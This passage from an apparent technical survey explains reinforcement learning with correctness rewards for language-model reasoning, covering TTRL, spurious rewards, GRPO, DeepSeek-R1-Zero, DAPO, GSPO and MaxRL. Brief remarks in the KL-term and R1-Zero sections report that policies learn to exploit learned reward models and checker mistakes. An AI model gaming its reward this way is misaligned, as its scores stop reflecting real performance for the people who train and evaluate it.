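Some methods use no reference answers. Their signal can come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers, as in the coherence objectives of a later section. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known of these methods, test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the method samples 64 traces and takes their most common answer as the reference. It then trains the policy on 32 of the traces, with a reward of 1 for each trace whose answer matches the reference and 0 for the rest.

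The method is named for its training material, the test questions themselves without their answers. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues also found that a model trained on one test improved on the others, so the gains did not come only from settling on answers to particular questions.

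In the running example, the method reinforces a wrong answer. The most probable answer is 120, which is incorrect but wins the vote in almost every group of 64. Trace D then gets a reward of 1, and all the correct traces get 0. The gradient is +0.25 for D's logit and −0.05 for A's, so 120 becomes more probable and more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a wrong answer's vote share grows from round to round.

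A low success rate does not by itself cause this. Suppose the model still answers 12 with probability 0.20 but spreads the rest evenly over eight wrong answers, at 0.10 each. The vote now usually picks 12, and training improves the model. The correct answer needs more votes than any other answer, but that can be less than half of the total. Larger groups make the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that some label errors generally cannot be identified or corrected without external supervision.

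At the start of one run in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, according to Gupta and Joshi. The scatter of the wrong answers also helps to explain this gap. When a wrong answer wins with a small share of the votes, most of the other traces are wrong too, and they rightly earn 0. In the running example, by contrast, only trace E gets the right reward, so 30% of the rewards are correct.

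It is less clear whether the method keeps working as training continues. In one longer run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed individual problems and, in Gupta and Joshi's account, found that models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of them and gained it for only 0.7%. The average success rate stayed flat or rose despite these losses, presumably because the models became more reliable on problems they could already solve. In another study in the survey, obtaining reference answers for a well-chosen 20% of the problems was enough to prevent collapse.

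### Why random rewards raised some scores

A checker that tosses a coin accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so 1 − a − b = 0 and the expected gradient is zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers gave a gain of 24.6 points, according to a critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu. Llama and OLMo models improved little under such rewards or got worse.

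Shao and colleagues base their explanation on GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but a token with probability 0.1 reaches it at 0.12. The limit therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards contain no information.

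One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing Python code in its reasoning, although nothing runs the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, reports that spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from about 65% to over 90%. In these models, responses with code were also more often correct.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. It attributes Qwen's gains to the test problems having been in its training data. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined Qwen's internals and proposes that training with spurious rewards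 switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, sharply reduced the Qwen base models' accuracy. Training could then raise the score just by teaching the model to use the format. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the same untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

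None of these explanations is conclusive. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to act as a training signal. In its account, the limit mainly makes the model's output less random, which can help a strong model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards and found that the result depended on the starting model and the content of the prompts. Two versions trained on identical traces and rewards changed by different amounts.

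In all the studies, such gains depend heavily on what the starting model can already do. A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5-Math model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from its reward. This caution applies to some of the most striking results for majority voting, but less to the smaller gains on Llama.

### Problems that have no short answer

When a question asks for a proof, the model can write it in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and facts already proved.

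The kernel can accept one attempt and reject another with the same conclusion because of a step in the middle, so this is no longer an answer-level signal. If trace C were a formal proof that 15% of 80 is 12, the kernel would reject it at the claim that 15% is 1.5. The model can still reason informally before it writes the proof, and the kernel does not check that reasoning.

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 possible faults. Some statements had no content, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove.

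The same difficulty arises when researchers use Lean to check short answers. In one method from the survey, a program translates the claim that the majority answer is correct into Lean and tries to prove it. In one comparison, models trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine tests, almost the same as the 35.56% for models trained with reference answers. About 15% of the answers that passed the check were wrong.

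## Policy-gradient training on right and wrong answers

A checker marks each sampled trace 1 or 0, and the training method uses these marks to update the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods do this with the formula for ∇p, which weights each trace's score, ∇log π(y|x), by its mark. The common methods differ mainly in how they adjust these weights.

### One training step

A training program repeats the same cycle thousands of times. For each question in a batch:

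1. It samples a group of G traces from the policy.
2. It extracts the final answers, and the checker gives each trace y_i a reward r_i of 1 or 0.
3. It subtracts a baseline from each reward, which gives the trace's advantage, adv_i.
4. It multiplies each trace's score by its advantage and averages the results over the group.

It then combines the averages for all the questions and moves the parameters a small distance in the resulting direction. The average in the fourth step is

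(1/G) Σ adv_i ∇log π(y_i|x), summed over the traces in the group.

With a baseline of zero, this is plain REINFORCE, which gives correct traces a weight of 1 and wrong traces a weight of 0. A baseline equal to the success rate p reduces the noise, but p is unknown. An obvious estimate is the fraction of correct traces in the group. However, this fraction includes the reward of the trace being weighted, and a baseline is only guaranteed to leave the expected gradient unchanged if it does not depend on that trace.

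The leave-one-out baseline avoids the problem by averaging the rewards of the other G − 1 traces:

adv_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1).

*Back to Basics* credits this estimator to Kool and colleagues, who published it in 2019. Lambert notes that leaving out the trace's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

Suppose a group of 8 traces for "What is 15% of 80?" contains two correct traces, A and C, and six wrong ones, four copies of D and two of E. For each correct trace, one of the other seven is correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.857. For each wrong trace, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286.

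With one logit per trace, this group's estimate is +0.107 for A and C, 0 for B, −0.143 for D and −0.071 for E. The exact gradient of p, worked out earlier, is +0.08 for A, +0.04 for B and C, −0.10 for D and −0.06 for E. B gets no credit because it did not appear in the sample, and C gets too much because it happened to appear once. These errors cancel out over many groups, but C's faulty working still gets credit because the exact gradient also rewards C.

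### Group Relative Policy Optimization

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek-AI's report on an earlier mathematical model. It simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method from 2017. PPO obtains its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished trace. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without it and compares each trace with its group:

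adv_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With 2 correct traces out of 8, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantage is 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct trace and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one.

| Correct traces out of 8 | Leave-one-out: correct | Leave-one-out: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
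|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.000 | −0.143 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.857 | −0.286 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.571 | −0.571 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.143 | −1.000 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Including a trace's own reward in the mean only multiplies the leave-one-out advantages by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 here. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The next section explains what objective this implies.

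GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping. Sampling traces is slow, so programs often sample a large batch and split it into parts, with one update for each part. By the later updates, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the traces. For token t of trace i, the ratio

w_{i,t} = π(y_{i,t}|x, earlier tokens) / π_old(y_{i,t}|x, earlier tokens)

compares the token's probability now with its probability when the program sampled it. GRPO maximises

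(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t min[w_{i,t} adv_i, clip(w_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) adv_i] − β KL,

where T_i is the number of tokens in trace i, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit.

If ε = 0.2 and a token's old probability was 0.5, the token's contribution to the gradient disappears once its probability rises above 0.6 in a correct trace or falls below 0.4 in a wrong one. If the probability has moved in the unwanted direction, taking the minimum keeps the gradient, so the update can still reverse the move. In the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

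For the KL term, *DeepSeekMath* uses the estimate u − log u − 1 at each token, where u is the token's probability under a reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Its gradient pulls the token's log-probability back with a strength of β(1 − u). If the policy has doubled a token's probability, u is 0.5, so the pull is 0.02 with the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.0005 with the β of 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both are small compared with an advantage of 1.73, but the KL term acts on every token, including those in groups whose rewards are all equal.

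Many later projects dropped the term. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the term was meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker removes this concern. It removes the concern only partly, since policies can also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. The term also affects how varied the model's solutions remain, which a later section covers.

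### The same credit for every token

The score of a trace is a sum over its tokens, so multiplying it by the advantage gives every token in the trace the same weight. In the group of 8 above, the false statement "15% is 1.5" has a weight of +0.857 in trace C and −0.286 in each copy of D. The correct multiplication in D also has a weight of −0.286, as does every token of E, even though E's only statement is true.

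Averaging over many traces partly separates good steps from bad ones. In the running example, the model can begin in three ways. The expected update for each opening is its probability times the difference between the success rate after that opening and the overall success rate of 0.20.

| Opening | Traces | Probability | Success rate after it | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 × 80 | A | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.08 |
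| 10% of 80 is 8 | B, E | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| 15% is 1.5 | C, D | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

Training discourages the false opening most, although no one has marked it as false. It also discourages the true statement "10% of 80 is 8", because this model usually stops there without adding the remaining 5%. The same update makes the model more likely to add the 5%, so later updates may favor this opening. The credit a step receives therefore depends on what the current policy tends to do next, not on whether the step is sound.

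A value model could assign credit to individual steps. A perfect one would estimate the chance of success as 0.20 before trace C begins, 0.09 after "15% is 1.5" and 1 at the end. If each step were credited with the change it causes, the false statement would get −0.11 and the rest of the trace +0.91. The true statement "10% of 80 is 8" would still get −0.06.

In practice, such predictions are hard to learn. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* argues that long traces make them even harder, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. It compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions instead of the actual final reward. At the common value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the full final reward counts at every token, it did nearly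 as well. Relying on learned predictions for finer credit therefore hurt performance in this test, though the comparison comes from the company that developed GRPO.

*DeepSeekMath* describes another way to vary the credit, called process supervision. It needs a separate model to score every step, and it gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

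The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a trained reward model, so its results do not show what a plain answer check can do. The best-known demonstration of this is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*).

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model trained mainly to predict text, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The prompt gave no instructions on how to reason. They gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for using the required tags. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

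Each round of sampling produced 8,192 traces, split into 16 minibatches with one update on each. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the latest policy replaced the reference model. The KL term therefore limited how far the policy moved from the latest reference model, not its total distance from DeepSeek-V3 Base.

Over 10,400 steps, the average success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common answer from several samples raised the result to 86.7%. The final model also scored 95.9% on MATH-500. Traces grew longer throughout training, and both length and accuracy jumped when Guo and colleagues doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

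The model was much weaker as a general assistant, scoring 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1, which added supervised stages and rewards for general tasks, scored 87.6% on that test but only 79.8% on AIME 2024, so answer and format rewards had already produced nearly all of the mathematical gain.

It is less clear how much of this skill was new. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" when the model began to write "wait" far more often while reconsidering its work. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 Base 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote this kind of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. They also found that self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

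They also give an extreme example of an unsuitable prompt template lowering a Qwen model's starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% on five mathematics tests with DeepSeek's prompt, compared with 38.2% when given only the question. This problem matters less for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because DeepSeek's prompt made the DeepSeek base model more likely to answer questions at all.

### Reproducing the result

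Other groups did not get the same results with GRPO alone. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and three academic partners, describes a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B that reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek-AI had reported for the same base model. The researchers then added five changes one by one and reached 50% in half the training steps DeepSeek-AI had used.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
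|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore traces cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise very long traces gradually | 41% |
| + weight tokens equally across the group | 42% |
| + replace uninformative groups | 50% |

Each figure averages 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so random sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The gains of one to three points are therefore uncertain, and they might have differed if the researchers had added the changes in another order. The total gain of 20 points is far too large to be sampling noise.

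The first and third changes deal with traces that reach the length limit before stating an answer. By default, such a trace counts as wrong, even if its working was sound so far. Ignoring these traces removes this form of false rejection. The gradual penalty, which rises from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, discourages excessive length by making the reward depend on the length of the trace as well as on its answer.

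### Groups in which every reward is the same

A group whose traces are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the policy gradient, because its advantages are all zero (see the table of advantages). At p = 0.20, this happens to 17% of groups of 8, nearly always because every trace is wrong. As training succeeds, groups with only correct traces become common, making up 44% of groups of 16 at p = 0.95.

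*DAPO* keeps sampling questions until the batch is filled with ones that have both right and wrong sampled answers. This requires more sampling, but the researchers point out that a few very long traces often determine how long a step takes anyway. In their tests, the model reached the same accuracy sooner with this method.

Dropping the uninformative groups without replacing them takes less compute. Their gradients were already zero, so dropping them changes only the number the total is divided by. This keeps updates from shrinking just because more questions have become easy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that dropping these groups improved the projected final accuracy, as did permanently removing any question the model had come to answer correctly at least 90% of the time.

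### Dividing by length and by standard deviation

GRPO divides each trace's contribution by its length, T_i. Suppose two wrong traces in the worked group have 100 and 1,000 tokens. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token's weight is −0.0058 in the short trace and −0.00058 in the long one. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less in longer wrong traces and reinforces each token more in shorter correct ones.

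Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the worked group become +0.75 and −0.25, which are 7/8 of the leave-one-out values. Apart from clipping, the method is then REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, up to a constant factor.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under GRPO, traces kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, this growth stopped and wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. Dr. GRPO therefore saves computation more than it improves results. The comparison also weakens the common inference that longer traces indicate better reasoning. The division by length is older than GRPO, since Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO programs they checked.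 It is unclear how much this division contributed to the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces, because the formula that Guo and colleagues published does not include it.

*DAPO* instead divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in the group then has equal influence for a given advantage, so a long stretch of gibberish in a wrong trace is penalized in proportion to its length. The measured gain was only one point, but the researchers report steadier training and a healthier growth in length.

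### Clipping and the probability ratio

The usual clipping limits hold back rare tokens more than common ones. In early runs, *DAPO* found that the model's output quickly lost its randomness, until some groups consisted of nearly identical traces. It raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, after which the output stayed more varied. It left the lower limit at 0.8 because a looser one would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

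Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to the ratio itself. Reweighting by a probability ratio corrects for an outdated policy when one averages over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so they argue that its ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long traces. Their method, GSPO, uses a single ratio for the whole trace:

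s_i = [π(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x)]^(1/T_i).

The ratio s_i is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If s_i passes its limit in the direction the advantage favours, the whole trace contributes nothing to the update.

The difference is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts used for a given trace changed after a single update, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO converged on this model only when they forced the model to reuse its earlier choice of experts. GSPO worked without this and trained the model faster, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

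GSPO's benefit seems to come from leaving out traces whose probability has changed too much. Its derivation suggests that it works by correcting for the outdated policy, but this is doubtful because the weight it applies is far from the full correction. Zheng and colleagues set the clipping limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004, and in a trace of 10,000 tokens, a mean ratio of 1.0004 corresponds to a true probability ratio of about 55. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on the same Qwen3 model by removing the ratio as a weight and keeping only the clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped with the originals.

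Researchers have since proposed many more variants. *UP* (2026) describes the trade-off behind them, which is that ratios make training unstable but clipping them limits exploration. MiniMax's CISPO caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, so rare tokens still contribute after their ratios reach the cap. SAPO, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), replaces the sudden cut-off of clipping with a gradual one.

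Several 2026 papers modify GSPO. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio for the whole trace hides differences between tokens, and combines it with per-token ratios. *HISPO* (2026) divides the trace into segments. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) aims to correct the division by length that remains in GSPO's gradient. All the tokens in a trace still share one advantage under these changes, so the training signal doesn't identify which step was wrong.

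Two other papers change what the program limits. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) clips the product of the ratio and the advantage, and reports consistent gains for several Qwen models. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) drops the ratio and instead filters out traces with extreme likelihoods. Filtering also works when the program uses each trace immediately, in which case all the ratios are 1 and ordinary clipping does nothing. The paper's experiments cover only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

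### How accuracy grows with compute

A method that wins a short, small experiment may lose a long one. To compare methods over longer runs, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on 1,000 mathematics questions held out from the training set and fitted the curve

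R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

GSPO and CISPO both seemed to have much higher ceilings than *DAPO*'s form of clipping. The program that samples traces and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratios. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation, the whole batch's or neither made little difference.

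Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the altered recipes reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Differences of about 0.02 in the ceiling are within the variation between repeated runs. Going back from CISPO to *DAPO*'s clipping, for example, reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. The repairs overlap, so one that looks essential when added to plain GRPO may add little once the others are in place.

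Other choices did change the final accuracy. Larger batches and longer traces slowed early progress but led to higher final accuracy. A larger mixture-of-experts model exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Using 8, 16, 24 or 32 traces per question made almost no difference when the total number of traces was fixed.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. For the mixture-of-experts model, the forecast held from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These tests support extrapolating to two to three times the compute already spent, but not much further.

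*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted its data almost perfectly. The line has no ceiling, and most runs end before a plateau would tell the two apart, so a ceiling estimated from a short run depends heavily on the assumed curve. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, while those for programming and planning varied more. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for a given amount of compute follow predictable power laws.

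Gains depend on the starting model as well as the amount of compute. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, it improved very little, but the same method produced much larger gains after further pre-training on mathematical text. Before reinforcement learning, *Olmo 3* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces to prepare its openly released reasoning models, then trains them on pairs of better and worse responses. The reinforcement learning stage adds several of the newer fixes to GRPO and covers more than mathematics and programming. The 32-billion-parameter model was the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release, but its final scores reflect all three stages, not just the answer rewards.

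## How each objective weights hard and easy questions

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest questions. Other methods weight questions differently. All questions share the same parameters and a limited number of updates, so the weighting affects which ones the model learns to solve.

### One function of the success rate

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that many methods with right-or-wrong rewards climb the same kind of objective:

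J = average of h(p) over the questions,

where p is a question's success rate and h is an increasing function. By the chain rule, the gradient of J is the average of h′(p) ∇p. The derivative h′(p) is therefore the question's weight.

Plain REINFORCE has h(p) = p, so every question has a weight of 1. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised training, has h(p) = log p and a weight of 1/p. For GRPO, suppose the group is large enough that the mean and standard deviation of its rewards match the true values, p and √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO's h(p) is approximately 2 arcsin √p.

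Groups are small in practice, and Davis and Recht also derive a formula for them. If s of the other traces in a group are correct, a trace has advantage b_s when it is correct and a_s when it is wrong. The question's weight is the gap b_s − a_s, averaged over the possible values of s. When p is close to zero, the other traces are almost always wrong. In a group of 16 where the other 15 traces are wrong, a trace's GRPO advantage is √15, or about 3.87, if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO's weight never exceeds √15 for groups of this size, although the large-group formula grows without limit as p approaches zero.

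| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correctness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Maximum likelihood, first 16 terms | 14.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| pass@16 | 13.8 | 0.56 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying a row by a constant has the same effect as changing the step size. The maximum likelihood weight rises fifty-fold from p = 0.5 to p = 0.01, while GRPO's weight in groups of 16 only about doubles. GRPO also gives a question at p = 0.9 more weight than one at p = 0.5.

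Each question's update is its weight times ∇p, which shrinks as p approaches zero, so a question with a large weight can still produce a small update. Suppose training could adjust a question's log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], directly. The derivative of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the weights gives an update of p(1 − p) for expected correctness, √(p(1 − p)) for large-group GRPO and 1 − p for maximum likelihood. At p = 0.01, these are about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.99. The first two are largest at p = 0.5, and only maximum likelihood has its largest update on the hardest questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports gradient measurements on ImageNet that fit this pattern. GRPO's gradients were largest for images with a success rate near 0.5, and maximum likelihood's were largest for images with a success rate near 0.

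Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much. With a single question, every increasing h gives the same optimization problem. With many questions and a sufficiently flexible model, every such h is maximized by a success rate of 1 on every question. They see no reason to prefer any h to h(p) = p, but they allow that the choice may affect how training proceeds. This effect is important because real training runs stop well before every success rate reaches 1.

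### The logarithm as a sum of pass@k terms

The logarithm has a close connection to pass@k. Its standard series gives

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent traces all fail, which equals 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients removes the constant 1 and leaves

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2) ∇pass@2 + (1/3) ∇pass@3 + …

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. The factor k cancels the 1/k on the k-th term, so that term adds (1 − p)^(k−1) to the question's weight. For "What is 15% of 80?", with p = 0.20, the terms add 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which sum to 1/p = 5.

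Expected correctness keeps only the first term. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* therefore describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. Keeping the first T terms gives a weight of

w_T(p) = [1 − (1 − p)^T] / p.

This weight is 1 when T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows, but it never exceeds T. With T = 16, a question with a success rate of p = 0.001 has a weight of about 15.9 instead of the 1,000 given by 1/p.

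### Dividing by the number of successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turns the series into a training method called MaxRL. It samples N traces, K of which are correct, and estimates the gradient as

(1/K) Σ r_i ∇log π(y_i|x), or zero if K = 0.

REINFORCE uses the same sum but divides it by N. As an earlier section explained, the expected value of the MaxRL estimate is pass@N × ∇log p. Since pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N and ∇log p is ∇p/p, the expected value equals w_N(p) ∇p. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the gradient of the series cut off after N terms, though it is biased for ∇log p.

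Extra samples reduce the noise in REINFORCE's estimate of a fixed objective, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

The practical version makes two changes. It subtracts the average score of all N traces, which has an expected value of zero, and it skips groups with no correct traces. In the remaining groups, the advantage is

adv_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (mean reward of the group).

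This objective differs from GRPO only in dividing by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. With 2 correct traces out of 8, the advantages are +3 for correct traces and −1 for wrong ones, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 in GRPO. With 1 correct trace out of 8, they are +7 and −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38.

Skipping the groups in which every trace fails removes only the N-th term from the series. In such a group, subtracting the average score would have made the failed traces less likely, which helps on average. Scores average to zero over all traces, and the correct ones contribute ∇p, so the wrong ones contribute −∇p. The other N − 1 traces in the group all fail with probability (1 − p)^(N−1), so the skipped updates would have added (1 − p)^(N−1) ∇p, which is the N-th term. The practical version is therefore unbiased for the series cut off after N − 1 terms. The researchers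 skip these groups anyway because doing so is simpler and worked better in their tests.

### Experiments with MaxRL

The researchers compared MaxRL with GRPO and with the leave-one-out method, using each batch of traces for one update. In the ImageNet test described earlier, MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood once it had at least 1,024 samples per image. GRPO improved with more samples but stayed behind.

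The next test used a model with about 3 million parameters, which learned to write routes through 17 × 17 mazes. The researchers generated a million mazes for training, held out 256 for testing, and gave the model brief supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed. They then ran 9,000 steps of reinforcement learning with between 4 and 128 traces per maze. The leave-one-out method did worse than MaxRL with 4 traces, and GRPO did worse than MaxRL with 16, even when both used 128 traces.

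One test with limited data used a language model with 360 million parameters, trained on GSM8K's school math problems for up to 50 passes through the training set with 128 traces per question. GRPO and the leave-one-out method reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. In a short run, either of the other methods would have produced a better single-answer model.

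The table gives final results in percent. The maze figures come from a separate, longer run with smaller batches. PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis, trains directly for pass@k, here with k = 16.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

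On GSM8K, the methods differ by only a few points at pass@1 but by more than 30 points at pass@1024. Most of MaxRL's advantage at pass@1024 comes from questions that the model solves occasionally. On the mazes, MaxRL is also far ahead at pass@1, which expected correctness is meant to maximise. The weighting therefore affected how much the model improved in training, as well as which questions training favoured.

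The largest experiment trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on POLARIS-53K, a set of about 50,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 1,000 steps, with 256 questions per step and 16 traces per question. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its pass@k exceeded that of both GRPO and the starting model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. MaxRL again trailed GRPO at first with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but not with the 4-billion-parameter model.

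On these four tests, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. The paper's headline figure of a twenty-fold efficiency gain is based on these results. It assumes a checker that always picks out a correct answer when the samples contain one. Good test suites for programs and proof checkers such as Lean come close to this, but no such checker is available for a new mathematics question with an unknown answer.

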